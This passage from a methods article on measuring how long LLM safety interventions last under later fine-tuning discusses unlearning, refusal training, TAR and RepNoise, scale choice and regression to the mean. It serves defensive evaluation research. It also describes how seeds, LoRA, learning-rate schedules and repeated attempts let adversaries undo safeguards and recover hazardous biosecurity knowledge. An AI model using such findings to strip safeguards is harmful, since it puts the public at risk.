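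| Adaptive-RMU | 61.4% | 26.3% | 56.5% | 30.7 points | 0.7 points | 2% |
| Gradient ascent | 26.8% | 25.7% | 25.7% | 31.3 points | 31.5 points | about 100% |

DPO initially removed very little accuracy, and relearning restored all of it. Adaptive-RMU had a strong initial effect and lost about 98% of it. The two methods therefore differed almost entirely in their initial effect, E(0). DPO's model regained only a fifth as much accuracy as Adaptive-RMU's because DPO had removed less, so regained accuracy alone makes DPO look far more durable than it was.

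The small effects that remain for the active methods may be noise. With 1,273 biosecurity and 1,987 cybersecurity questions, the standard error of a difference between two models is about 1.2 points, before accounting for pairing. Each method also had only one checkpoint and one amount of relearning, so the results don't show how much the seed matters or how quickly the knowledge returned.

Gradient ascent seems to have perfect persistence, but the model it produces does about as well as random guessing on general-knowledge questions. It can't relearn the hazardous material because it has lost most of its general ability. Even this persistence may not last, because relearning can partly repair the model. When Ataee and Triantafillou ran the same test on Zephyr-7B, the model damaged by gradient ascent regained 16.5 points on WMDP, and its general-knowledge score rose from 26.3% to 54.5%.

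A small recovery may come from an intervention that did nothing, one that persisted, or one that broke the model. Comparing accuracy right after unlearning with the control's accuracy shows whether the intervention did nothing, and a test of general knowledge shows whether it broke the model. After these checks, none of the 11 Llama checkpoints is a convincing example of persistence.

Researchers have to repeat the check for each model, because a method can have a large initial effect on one and almost none on another. Adaptive-RMU lowered Llama's accuracy by 30.7 points but Zephyr's by about 1.3, and Zephyr then regained 1.2.

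The sensitivity measure is useful for spotting models that need further testing, but it can't replace these checks, because E(0) has to come from behaviour. Across the 11 Llama checkpoints, larger shifts on the hazardous text went with larger recoveries (a rank correlation of 0.65), but this mostly reflects the contrast between the active methods and the ones that changed nothing. Among the five active methods, DPO had the largest shift and the smallest recovery. On Qwen3-32B, NPO produced a shift of about 10% without lowering WMDP accuracy. Ataee and Triantafillou leave open whether the WMDP questions missed a real effect or the internal change did not affect behaviour.

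### Floors, ceilings and over-refusal

The measured initial effect can be misleading even when the starting score is precise. On WMDP, unlearning can't usefully push the score below the 25% expected from guessing. Llama-3.1-8B started at 69.8% on biosecurity and 44.2% on cybersecurity, so the largest useful drops were about 45 and 19 points. Adaptive-RMU brought both scores close to 25%. The difference between its initial effects, 43 and 19 points, therefore reflects the difference in starting scores and doesn't show that the method worked better on biosecurity.

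A floor can also hide the start of a decline in an intervention's effect. Two models may both score 25% even though one has only just lost the ability to answer and the other is much further from recovering it. Later training could weaken both interventions for some time before either score changed.

In tests of refusal, the attack success rate cannot fall below zero. In Larsen's study, Llama 3.1 8B fully complied with only 5.9% of the direct requests, as scored by the Llama judge. Additional safety training could therefore lower that rate by at most 5.9 percentage points, and with 240 prompts the standard error of the starting rate alone would be 1.5 points. Harder prompts, such as jailbreaks, would leave more room to see an effect.

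The control may have the opposite problem. Suppose it answers 95% of harmful prompts at the start, while the treated model answers 50%. If later training makes both models more compliant, the control's rate can rise by only 5 points, while the treated model's can rise by up to 50. The effect will shrink even if the later training pushes both models equally hard.

Over-refusal inflates the initial effect. Suppose an intervention lowers the attack success rate from 60% to 10% but also raises refusals of harmless requests from 5% to 45%. Part of the 50-point effect comes from a general reluctance to answer. Later training on ordinary helpful answers will probably reduce that reluctance, which may raise the attack success rate. A test that used only harmful prompts would make this look like a loss of safety training. Testing the models with and without the intervention on harmless prompts, before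 and after the later training, would show how much of the change was a return to normal helpfulness.

Unlearning can be similarly indiscriminate. On Llama-3.1-8B, Adaptive-RMU removed 54% of the accuracy on hazardous questions and 49% on related questions about subjects such as virology and computer security. RMU, the method it is based on, removed 48% and 28%, so it had a smaller initial effect but was apparently more selective. However, the sample from each set of related questions was only 40, so accuracy on each set has a standard error of roughly seven percentage points.

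Incoherent answers can also make a model look safe. In Larsen's study, full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1, possibly because the models were writing less coherently and failing to engage with the requests. A badly damaged model could have a low attack success rate for the same reason.

Some answers that count as compliance are harmless. When Fraser and colleagues asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law, a fine-tuned Llama replied with a vague remark about the economy, and the judge marked the request as fulfilled. A separate tool rated the reply's toxicity at 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.90 for a fine-tuned Mistral's reply. If many of the control's "harmful" answers are like Llama's, its attack success rate is too high, and so is the initial effect calculated from it.

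## Comparing decline from different starting levels

When two interventions start with different initial effects, researchers need to choose a scale for measuring the loss before they can say which one fades faster. Different reasonable scales can lead to opposite conclusions.

### Three scales for the same loss

Suppose intervention C makes a model refuse 90% of harmful prompts, and later training lowers this to 70%. Intervention D starts at 40%, and the same training lowers it to 25%. The untreated control never refuses, so each rate is also the intervention's effect in percentage points.

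| Scale | Loss of C (90% to 70%) | Loss of D (40% to 25%) | Which loses more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 15 | C |
| Proportion of the starting rate | 22% | 37.5% | D |
| Log-odds | 1.35 | 0.69 | C |

The log-odds of a rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)). They are 0 at 50% and grow without limit as the rate approaches 100%. C's log-odds fall from ln(90/10) = 2.20 to ln(70/30) = 0.85, and D's from −0.41 to −1.10.

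Percentage points are the right scale for someone who cares about how many harmful requests get through. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, C's model refuses 200 fewer than before and D's refuses 150 fewer.

A developer choosing between strengthening an intervention and protecting it needs the proportional loss, which is one minus the retained fraction. Scores that normalise the recovery of unlearned knowledge also use proportions. But a proportion depends on what researchers count. D lost a larger proportion of its refusals than C did, but if every answer that isn't a refusal is harmful, C's attack success rate triples, from 10% to 30%, while D's rises by a quarter, from 60% to 75%.

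Log-odds can measure how hard the later training pushed against the model's tendency to refuse. They account for the fact that even a strong push may barely change the refusal rate when a model refuses nearly everything or nearly nothing. A push as strong as the one C received would have lowered D's refusal rate from 40% to about 15%. This interpretation assumes that the refusal rate rises along a particular S-shaped curve as the tendency to refuse increases, and a different curve could give a different answer.

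### Which comparisons survive a change of scale

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the problem with a 100-kilometre car journey. Driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed was 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it was 60 km/h.

They call a difference like the one between C and D removable, because changing the scale while keeping all the scores in the same order could make the two losses equal. C's fall from 90% to 70% and D's fall from 40% to 25% cover separate parts of the range, so a new scale can stretch either one without changing the other. It could also make D's loss the larger.

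Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, worked through a similar case for memory tests. In a hypothetical experiment, the probability of a correct answer falls more between two tests in one condition than in another. Loftus drew four possible curves linking that probability to the quality of the stored information. With two of the curves, the condition with the larger fall in probability also loses more quality. With another, both conditions lose the same amount, and with the last, the other condition loses more. Equal losses are no easier to interpret, since a change of scale can make them unequal.

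When two interventions start at different levels, only a crossover shows which one declined more on every scale that keeps the scores in order. Interventions A and B, from the earlier example, have crossed over after 300 steps of later training, when A's attack success rate has risen from 10% to about 59% and B's from 40% to about 52%. A's range contains all of B's, so A has lost more on any such scale. After 50 steps, A has risen from 10% to 33% and B from 40% to 43%. A's loss is about eight times as large in percentage points, but the two ranges don't overlap, so the comparison still depends on the scale.

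A second kind of crossover occurs when later training makes one model safer and the other less safe. Changing the scale used to measure safety cannot reverse the direction of either change.

At step 100, A and B both have an attack success rate of 45%. If the rates are exactly equal, A has again lost more on every scale, but researchers can't establish exact equality from noisy scores. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such cases "borderline nonremovable" and warn against treating a statistically insignificant difference as proof of no difference. The risk of this mistake is greatest when scores are near the top or bottom of their range, where real differences are hard to detect.

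Clear crossovers may be rare. Of 66 statistically significant interactions in a year of *Psychology and Aging* articles, Wagenmakers and colleagues classified only four as nonremovable, meaning that no monotonic rescaling of the outcome could eliminate them. According to *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, this dependence on scale affects yes-or-no outcomes and scales with a floor and a ceiling, among others, and refusal rates have both features.

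### The dispute over forgetting

Memory researchers argued for years about whether people forget well-learned material more slowly. In 1983, Slamecka and McElree had people learn verbal material to one of two levels and tested them after delays of up to five days. The gap between the two groups' scores stayed about the same, so the forgetting curves were vertically parallel. They concluded that forgetting did not depend on the level of initial learning.

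Loftus (1985), in *Evaluating Forgetting Curves*, replied with an analogy from physics. Two chunks of the same radioactive material weigh 20 and 10 units, and the weight of each is proportional to e^(−t), where t is in days. On the first day the large chunk loses 12.6 units and the small one loses 6.3. After 0.69 days the large chunk weighs 10 units, and from then on it decays exactly as the small one did from the start, so its curve is the small chunk's curve shifted to the right. Someone who compared the vertical gap between the curves at different times would wrongly conclude that large chunks decay differently.

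Loftus therefore proposed measuring the time that performance takes to fall from one given level to another. If this time is the same for well-learned and poorly learned material, the curves are horizontally parallel and initial learning has no effect on forgetting. In a 1929 study by Krueger, one group practised a list for 150% of the trials needed to master it, and another group for 200%. Recall fell from 4.65 items to 2.05 in 3.0 days for the first group and 4.1 days for the second. Loftus found the same pattern in four other studies, including one of Slamecka and McElree's own experiments, and concluded that better learning slows forgetting.

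This method's main advantage is that its results don't depend on the scale. Any change of scale moves all the points at one height to the same new height, so the time between two heights stays the same.

Vertical comparisons have another weakness at long delays. As Wagenmakers and colleagues point out, recall eventually approaches zero however good it was at first, so well-learned material must lose more items. Similarly, if enough later training erases the effects of both A and B, A will lose 50 points and B only 20, but A's larger loss would not be evidence that strong interventions are more fragile.

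Slamecka objected that Loftus's method compares memories of different ages. By the time the well-learned list has fallen to the level at which the other list started, it is older. Jost's law holds that, of two equally strong memories, the older one fades more slowly. The longer time that Loftus found might therefore reflect the age of the memory rather than how well people had learned it.

Loftus and Bamber (1990) help explain this objection in *Learning-Forgetting Independence, Unidimensional Memory Models, and Feature Models*. They proved that the curves must be horizontally parallel if a single number fully describes the state of a memory. Every memory then passes through the same states as it is learned and forgotten, whereas if the state has several dimensions, two memories may pass through different ones. When the curves aren't horizontally parallel, two memories with equal scores can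 decline differently from then on, and age may be part of the reason.

Another psychologist, Bogartz, proposed a looser definition of independence. Loftus and Bamber write the two definitions as

Loftus: P = m[g(O) · e^(−T)]

Bogartz: P = m[g(O) · e^(−f(T))]

P is performance, O is the amount of original learning and T is the time since learning. m, g and f can be any functions that always increase. In Bogartz's version, f allows forgetting to speed up or slow down over time, as long as it does so equally for all memories. Between any two times, every memory loses the same proportion of its stored information, however well the person learned it. Bogartz fitted this equation to existing data and concluded, like Slamecka, that forgetting is independent of initial learning.

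He also objected that Loftus had no way to estimate the error in a horizontal comparison, because experimenters test people at fixed times and observe only the variation in their scores. Loftus and Bamber accepted this but noted that Bogartz's own statistical method solves the problem. It can test whether f is a straight line, which Loftus's definition requires it to be.

Wixted (1990), in *Analyzing the Empirical Course of Forgetting*, found that the data Bogartz had used were also compatible with models that imply other relations between learning and forgetting. More fundamentally, he argued that the researchers were using "rate of forgetting" for different quantities. His example has two curves for the number of items recalled after time T:

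Better-learned list: Y = 6e^(−0.5T) + 4

Other list: Y = 4e^(−0.5T) + 1

In the first unit of time, the better-learned list loses 2.4 items and the other loses 1.6, so by this measure better learning speeds up forgetting. But the better-learned list takes 1.39 units to fall from 5 items to 4.5, while the other takes 0.27, so by this second measure better learning slows forgetting. Each list takes 1.39 units to lose half the items it will ever lose, so by this third measure better learning makes no difference.

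These results don't contradict each other, and Wixted argues that the choice between them depends on the purpose of the research. Slamecka wanted to describe performance, whereas Loftus wanted to learn about the process behind it. For safety interventions, percentage points are enough if a developer wants to know how many harmful requests a particular model will answer after an update, but they are not enough to show that later training degrades strong and weak interventions through different processes.

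*Influence of degree of learning on rate of forgetting of tonal sequences* reports two experiments that again found no interaction between initial learning and delay, extending Slamecka and McElree's result to musical material. But forgetting curves that are parallel on one scale may not be parallel on another, so more data of the same kind can't settle whether the rate of forgetting depends on initial learning.

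### Matching the starting scores

Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing interventions that start at the same level. They could give D more safety training, or C less, until both models refuse 60% of harmful prompts. If later training lowers C to 45% and D to 30%, D has lost more on every scale, because it fell from 60% to 45% as C did and then fell another 15 points.

This conclusion assumes that the starting levels are equal and that matching them hasn't changed how long the effect lasts. *Measuring forgetting* (Elliott, Isaac and Muhlert, 2014) describes how the second assumption can fail. Huppert and Piercy showed pictures to seven people with amnesia for 4 or 8 seconds each and to six healthy people for 1 second each, so that both groups recognised about the same number after ten minutes. The two groups forgot at similar rates over the next week, which suggested that amnesia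 impairs learning but not retention.

However, longer exposures meant more time between seeing a typical picture and taking the first test. By then, the people with amnesia might already have gone through more of the period when forgetting is fastest, which would make their later forgetting look slower. Showing healthy people a blank screen after each picture fixes this by making everyone wait equally long.

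Extra safety training could also distort the comparison. It might raise D's refusal rate to 60% partly by causing over-refusal, which later training on helpful answers may quickly remove. D would then seem fragile because of how researchers had matched it.

Matching also works badly at a floor or ceiling, where equal scores can hide real differences.

### Regression to the mean

Researchers might run each method many times and keep the runs whose starting scores happen to match, instead of adjusting the training. This can make the methods appear to differ in persistence when they don't.

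Suppose method X gives an average refusal rate of 80% and method Y gives 60%. Within each method, the true rates of individual runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, and testing adds an error with the same standard deviation, about what a test of 100 prompts would produce. Researchers then select runs of both methods that score 70%.

A run of X that scores 70% is unusually low for X. Some of the shortfall is probably real, and some is probably bad luck in the test. If the true rates and the errors are normally distributed, the expected true rate is

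expected true rate = m + r(x − m)

where m is the method's average, x is the measured score, and r is the reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between runs. Here r is 25/(25 + 25) = 0.5.

| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average refusal rate of all runs | 80% | 60% |
| Measured rate of the selected runs | 70% | 70% |
| Expected true rate of the selected runs | 75% | 65% |

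Suppose the later training has no effect. On the next test, the selected X runs will score about 75% and the selected Y runs about 65%. X will seem to have grown stronger and Y to have faded, although neither has changed. The scores have moved back towards each method's average, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

From the formula, the false difference is

(1 − r) × (average of X − average of Y)

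which is 0.5 × 20 = 10 points in this example. With a reliability of 0.9, it would be only 2 points. The error always favours the method with the higher average, so a strong method will also look durable.

Researchers who evaluate public policies face the same risk when they compare changes over time in two groups. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* warns that matching the groups on their earlier outcomes reduces bias in some settings and creates it in others. *A Quasi-Experimental Study of the Effects of Pre-Kindergarten Education on Pediatric Asthma*, drawing on earlier work, explains that the bias grows when the groups start further apart (a larger difference between the averages) and when each person's outcomes are less consistent over time (a lower r).

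The simplest protection is to test the selected runs again with new prompts before the later training begins. In the example, this second test would give about 75% for X and 65% for Y, and the researchers would see that their runs didn't match. They could also adjust the amount of safety training until the two methods have equal averages, which would eliminate the false difference.

### Comparing rates at the same level

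Researchers can use Loftus's method to compare how fast two interventions weaken even if they start at different levels. They wait until the stronger one has weakened to a level that the other also passes through, then measure how fast each declines from that level.

A's effect starts at 50 points and B's at 20. With the half-lives calculated earlier, A's effect reaches 20 points at about step 76 and 15 points at step 100, so it falls from 20 points to 15 in about 24 steps. B's effect takes 100 steps to fall by the same amount. A's effect therefore fades about four times as fast over this range, and changing the scale would not alter that.

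The comparison assumes that a model's current score alone determines its future scores under a given kind of later training. This might be false, because two models could both refuse half of the harmful prompts while one refuses mainly requests about weapons and the other mainly requests about fraud. Loftus recognised the equivalent problem in memory research, where people who learn a list by forming mental images may get the same score as people who learn it by repetition but not be in the same state.

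Slamecka's objection about age also applies. When A reaches 20 points, it has already had 76 steps of later training, while B has had none. Developers often reduce the step size as training goes on, so an intervention that reaches a given level late would undergo smaller steps from then on and seem more durable. Keeping the step size constant removes this difference, though choosing a unit of time raises other problems.

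Researchers also need checkpoints close enough together to estimate when each curve passes the chosen level. Noise makes this harder where a curve is flat. Around 20 points, an error of 2 points in the measured effect shifts the estimated time by about 8 steps for A and 35 for B. Regression to the mean can also affect the estimate, because the first checkpoint below the chosen level often scored low by chance, and the next tends to score higher. It is safer to fit a smooth curve through all the checkpoints and use the point where it crosses the level.

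### Varying the strength of the intervention

The most informative design applies each method at several strengths and puts all the resulting models through the same later training. One way to vary the strength is to change the number of safety examples, as in *LoX*. This design also takes the most compute. Three strengths of two methods, with five seeds each, would require 30 treated runs.

Researchers can use such a family of curves to estimate how each method would do from a common starting level. Suppose two versions of X start at refusal rates of 60% and 80% and end at 40% and 64%, while two versions of Y start at 55% and 75% and end at 35% and 47%. If the relation between starting and ending rates is roughly linear for each method, then from a start of 70%, X would end at about 52% and Y at about 44%. Y would lose about 26 percentage points and X about 18, and researchers can make this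 comparison without selecting runs by their scores.

Researchers should group runs by how many safety examples each run received, not by their measured starting scores. A run whose first score is high by luck will usually score lower on the next test, so grouping runs by first score makes strong starts appear to fade faster.

This design assumes that a larger dose of a method produces more of the same effect, not a different kind of effect. Researchers can partly test this by checking whether the curve for a strong version matches the curve for a weak one after a shift in time. The curves should match if a single number describes the state of the model and the later training stays the same throughout.

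Another test can reveal whether any scale exists on which all the versions lose equal amounts. It needs at least three strengths and three checkpoints. The refusal rates below use the numbers from a hypothetical example in Loftus's 1978 paper:

| Version | Before later training | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Medium | 65% | 50% | 45% |
| Weak | 55% | 35% | 10% |

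The versions stay in the same order, so there is no crossover, but no scale can make their three declines equal. Suppose that on some scale they all lose x in the first 100 steps and y in the next 100. After 100 steps, the strong version (70%) is still above the medium version's start (65%), so it must have started more than x above the medium version. After 200 steps, the medium version (45%) is above the weak version after 100 (35%), so it must have started more than y above the weak version. The strong version therefore started more than x + y above the weak version and should still be above the weak version's start (55%) after 200 steps, but it is at 50%.

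These numbers violate a condition that Loftus calls double cancellation. A violation shows that the strengths decline differently on every scale, but not which one is most durable. It is convincing only if the scores are precise. With 100 prompts per score, the difference between 50% and 55% has a standard error of about 7 points, so this violation could easily be due to chance.

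## Choosing the later training and the unit of time

The comparisons so far put every model through the same later training, so they show which intervention lasts longer under that training. Other data or another learning rate could change how fast each effect declines, and even which declines faster. Intervention A's half-life of 58 steps therefore depends on both A and the later training. Similarly, how long a safe holds out depends on the burglar's tools, and the TL-15 rating specifies both the time and the tools. A safe with this rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Qi and colleagues give this example in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and call for equally specific claims about safeguards.

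### Settings that change the rate of decline

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor training settings cause much of the safety loss others have blamed on fine-tuning itself. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly and varied three settings. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights, and the batch size is the number of examples the model processes at a time. Gradient accumulation combines the adjustments from several batches into one step, which has much the same effect as a larger batch. A lower learning rate, larger batches and more accumulation all made the models safer. Better settings cut the attack success rate from 15.96% to 4.62%.

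The models might have stayed safe only because they learned less. To check this, Kim and colleagues trained the slower models for more epochs (passes through the data) and measured usefulness on MT-Bench, where another model scores answers from 1 to 10. Usefulness stayed similar. With a lower learning rate and more epochs, the attack success rate fell from 15.56% to 8.56%, while the MT-Bench score stayed around 3.9. The researchers suspect that large, noisy steps push a model out of a "safety basin", a region of possible weights in which it remains safe. They also tried keeping a running average of the weights:

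θ_avg ← η · θ_avg + (1 − η) · θ_t

where θ_t is the weights at step t and η is a number just below 1. The average changes slowly, so it stays closer to the original model. This lowered the attack success rate to about 3%.

The study had no untreated control. If an untreated model would have answered 60% of the prompts harmfully throughout, and the treated model answered none harmfully before fine-tuning, the safety training kept 73% of its initial effect under the worse settings and 92% under the better ones. The measured rates may be somewhat inaccurate because they come from keyword matching, which counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as unsafe.

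The choice of data made an even larger difference. Kim and colleagues also tried ORCA, another harmless collection of instructions and answers.

| Later training | Examples | Attack success rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 14,400 | 15.96% | 3.88 |
| ORCA | 15,000 | 0.0% | 4.83 |
| Alpaca | 49,800 | 18.46% | 4.98 |
| ORCA | 50,000 | 0.19% | 5.04 |

Someone who tested only with ORCA would conclude that the safety training was almost impossible to undo. ORCA resembled a set of safety examples more than Dolly and Alpaca did, but the similarity was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the researchers doubt that this resemblance fully explains the result.

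The learning rate can also determine whether an experiment detects any decline. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) tested several versions of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. One was trained with RMU, a standard unlearning method. Others used the paper's own method, which uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret. When a text activates enough features linked to a hazardous subject, the method suppresses those features.

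The researchers then trained each version for ten epochs on the WMDP biosecurity questions. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the RMU model quickly regained accuracy and eventually did better than the original model after the same training. Applying the new method to the RMU model whenever it answered questions kept its accuracy near 25%, the level of guessing. At a learning rate of 0.000001, none of the versions changed much, so a test at that rate alone would have made RMU look as durable as the others. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that companies could limit the learning rate in their fine-tuning services as an extra defence. Because the researchers trained the models on the test questions, some of the regained accuracy may reflect memorised answers.

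The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that the learning rate affects more than the speed of training, because their slower models stayed safer even after extra training had made them equally useful. A lower rate can also slow training, however. In the simplest kind of training, each step moves the weights by the learning rate times the gradient, so ten small steps at 0.000001 move them about as far as one at 0.00001. Ten epochs at the lower rate might therefore amount to only one at the higher rate, and longer training might have brought the knowledge back.

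The effect of low-rank updates (LoRA) depends on the intervention. LoRA made the early collapse of refusals less severe in experiments by Guo and colleagues. However, it largely broke TAR, an intervention that its developers had designed to survive later training.

### Re-testing a claim of durability

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, comes from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It starts with ordinary unlearning, which pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random values. It then simulates attempts to undo the unlearning, each up to 64 steps long, and adjusts the weights to make these attempts fail. In simplified form, this second stage minimises

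λ₁ · L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

averaged over many simulated attempts. Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after one of them. L_TR is small if the model is still maximally unsure of the next word in hazardous text, L_retain is small if its ordinary abilities are intact, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance.

The first version of the paper claimed that adversaries could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". It reported tests against 28 kinds of later training, some as long as 5,000 steps.

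Qi and colleagues used the developers' checkpoints to re-test this claim and a similar one for RepNoise, which makes a model's activations on harmful questions resemble random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code always presented the examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them, using five random seeds at each learning rate. The published results fell within the range of these runs, but at two of the three learning rates, the worst run was almost as harmful as a model without RepNoise.

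TAR's results also depended on the random seed. Its biosecurity model began at about 25% accuracy on WMDP. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original fine-tuning set-ups with five seeds each. In the original tests, two of these set-ups had not raised accuracy, and the third had raised it to about 45%. In the repeats, all three exceeded 60% at least once, close to the model's accuracy before TAR.

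The training software also mattered. When Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' code with a widely used library, both safeguards failed more consistently. TAR also failed more consistently under a slightly different learning-rate schedule. It seems to have worked partly by making the first few training steps unstable, with updates so large that they damaged the model. Its effect was much less durable when training remained stable.

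A change in scoring, with no later training, showed that the usual WMDP test had overstated the initial effect for the first released TAR model. That test compares the probabilities of the letters A to D as the model's next word, and the model scored about 25% on it. The model scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in its normal chat format and had GPT-4o or a person read the full answers.

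A second TAR model no longer had this weakness, but it often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% before TAR to 4.8%. Its rate of compliance with unsafe requests in one benchmark rose from 22.2% to 32.2%. TAR was an intervention against hazardous knowledge, but it was also later training that weakened the effect of the refusal training Meta had already given the model.

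The developers also averaged their results, which made TAR look even stronger. Of the 28 kinds of later training, 20 used the same dataset with different settings, and only two used LoRA. If 26 of them left accuracy at 28% and the two with LoRA raised it to 65%, the average would be only 30.6%, even though anyone using LoRA could recover most of the knowledge. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend emphasising the worst result when the concern is a deliberate adversary.

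Tamirisa and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper. They removed hazardous material from the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities and retrained their models. That material explained the weakness in the chat format. A fault in the training software had also overridden their random seeds, so the tests had used only example orders already used in TAR's simulations. After correcting this, they confirmed that results varied at 1,000 steps, but TAR held up consistently for 500 steps in nearly all their tests. The revised tests therefore use 500 steps by default, with three seeds for each of 26 kinds of later training.

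The revised biosecurity results still show a large advantage over RMU. The table assumes that the untreated model would have stayed at 70.5%.

| Intervention | WMDP accuracy before | Average accuracy after | Initial effect | Remaining effect | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 39.3 points | 5.6 points | 14% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 42.4 points | 35.3 points | 83% |

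The 83% may partly reflect damage to the model. Tamirisa and colleagues report that general knowledge was also low where hazardous knowledge stayed suppressed after the later training. TAR protected refusals less well. After fine-tuning on harmful conversations, the attack success rate averaged 63.9% with TAR, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model.

TAR's persistence depended on which kinds of later training the simulations had included. Two-stage training had broken earlier versions of TAR, raising accuracy to 58.7%. After the developers added a 64-step form of this training to the simulations, the full 500 steps raised accuracy to only 29.7%. This is good evidence that the developers can repair known weaknesses, but little evidence of how TAR would hold up under kinds of later training that nobody has tried.

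The two groups also got different results with harmless data. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on economics texts, its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.7% on economics questions but only from 28.1% to 30.1% on hazardous biology questions. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on the biology texts whose content TAR was supposed to preserve, it regained much of the hazardous knowledge. The economics training used one-tenth the learning rate, so either the subject or the learning rate could explain the difference.

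### Steps, tokens and distance

After choosing the later training, researchers need a unit for measuring how much of it has taken place. Steps are the easiest to count, but the amount of training in a step varies. The revised TAR tests include batches of 32, 64 and 128 examples, so 500 steps can mean 16,000, 32,000 or 64,000 examples. A learning rate that changes during training also makes some steps larger than others.

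Epochs are worse for comparing datasets. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* describes fine-tuning on 12,750 Alpaca examples, with answers averaging 676 tokens (words or pieces of words), and on 2,201 multiple-choice science questions with single-token answers. One epoch therefore contains about 8.6 million answer tokens for Alpaca and 2,201 for the science questions.

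Counting tokens removes this difference but doesn't measure how much the model learns from them. A thousand tokens that the model already predicts well will hardly change its weights, while a thousand surprising ones may change them a lot.

Researchers could instead measure how far the weights have moved, which is the length of the vector θ_t − θ_0. This distance accounts for the learning rate and for how surprising the data are. But safety may depend on a few sensitive directions, as Springer and colleagues argue, so two models' weights could move equally far while the models lose very different amounts of safety.

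Moving the weights the same distance can also have different effects in models that initially behave identically. In the earlier toy example, the version with weights of 1 and 1 moved by 0.014 in one step, and the version with 0.1 and 10 moved by 0.1. The second moved about 7 times as far, but its output changed about 50 times as much.

Measuring the change in outputs avoids this problem. Researchers can give the original and the fine-tuned model the same passages and compare their probabilities for each possible next word, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

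D(t) = average over passages of Σ p₀(w) · ln(p₀(w)/p_t(w))

where p₀(w) is the original model's probability for word w and p_t(w) is the fine-tuned model's. D is zero if the two models always agree. It depends on the passages, however, and harmful prompts should not be among them. Otherwise, a loss of refusals would itself advance the clock, and an intervention that failed quickly would seem to have had more later training.

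Even a good measure of distance describes only how the model changed, not what the training achieved. A developer cannot easily decide whether a model that loses half its safety by D = 0.2 is acceptable, because customers don't use divergence to decide when to stop fine-tuning.

### Measuring cost

When the concern is an adversary, the natural unit is the amount of computing the later training takes. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an adversary who can run perhaps 1,000 to 5,000 training steps but does not have a significant fraction of the computing used for pre-training, since an adversary with that much could train a model without safeguards.

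These two limits are very far apart. At 64 examples per step and 256 tokens per example, 5,000 steps use about 82 million tokens. Meta pre-trained Llama 3, the model in these experiments, on more than 15 trillion tokens, roughly 180,000 times as many. An intervention that survived 5,000 steps would withstand cheap attempts to undo it, but not necessarily every attempt a well-funded group might consider worthwhile.

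Cost also changes how to interpret variation between seeds. Suppose that 1,000 steps of later training restore the hazardous knowledge 30% of the time. The average result may look reassuring, but an adversary can try again and keep the best model. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance for each. With p = 0.3 and five attempts, it is 83%. An intervention that usually survives 1,000 steps would therefore usually fail against an adversary with a budget of 5,000. For a customer who fine-tunes once by accident, the relevant figure is still 30%.

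An adversary's total effort includes the search for settings that work, so counting only the steps in the successful run understates it. An intervention that forces an adversary to try many settings has some value even if one eventually works, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that TAR and RepNoise may increase the effort required in this way.

### Comparing models at equal gain

Customers fine-tune a model to make it better at a task. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* therefore argues that safety studies should choose their settings by performance on that task, as practitioners usually do, because the settings are otherwise arbitrary. The original tests of SaLoRA and SafeLoRA, two well-known methods for preserving safety, used different learning rates, numbers of epochs, harmful questions and judges, so their published results are hard to compare.

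The same principle can define an intervention's effect in terms of the improvement, or gain, on the task:

E(g) = (attack success rate of the control at gain g) − (attack success rate of the treated model at gain g)

The two models may need different numbers of steps to reach g. If we instead compare them after the same number of steps, an intervention that merely makes a model hard to train will look durable, because the treated model will have learned less.

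Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with LoRA for five epochs. They used Alpaca and four tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics and science questions. They gave each checkpoint 1,840 unsafe prompts and had Llama Guard judge the answers. Harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and fell later, while accuracy on the task was usually highest at the end. A test after one epoch would often have measured the models when they were least safe, before most customers would have stopped training. The researchers don't know why safety recovered.

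They also tested SafeLoRA, which modifies the weights after LoRA training. It uses the difference between aligned and unaligned versions of the model to identify directions associated with safety, then projects updates that deviate too much from those directions back onto them. For each task, they reported the most accurate checkpoint from ordinary LoRA, the most accurate from SafeLoRA, and the SafeLoRA checkpoint with the fewest harmful answers.

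| Model and task | Method | Gain in accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | LoRA | 22.5 points | 6.93% |
| | SafeLoRA, safest | 3.8 points | 2.50% |
| | SafeLoRA, most accurate | 21.8 points | 3.18% |
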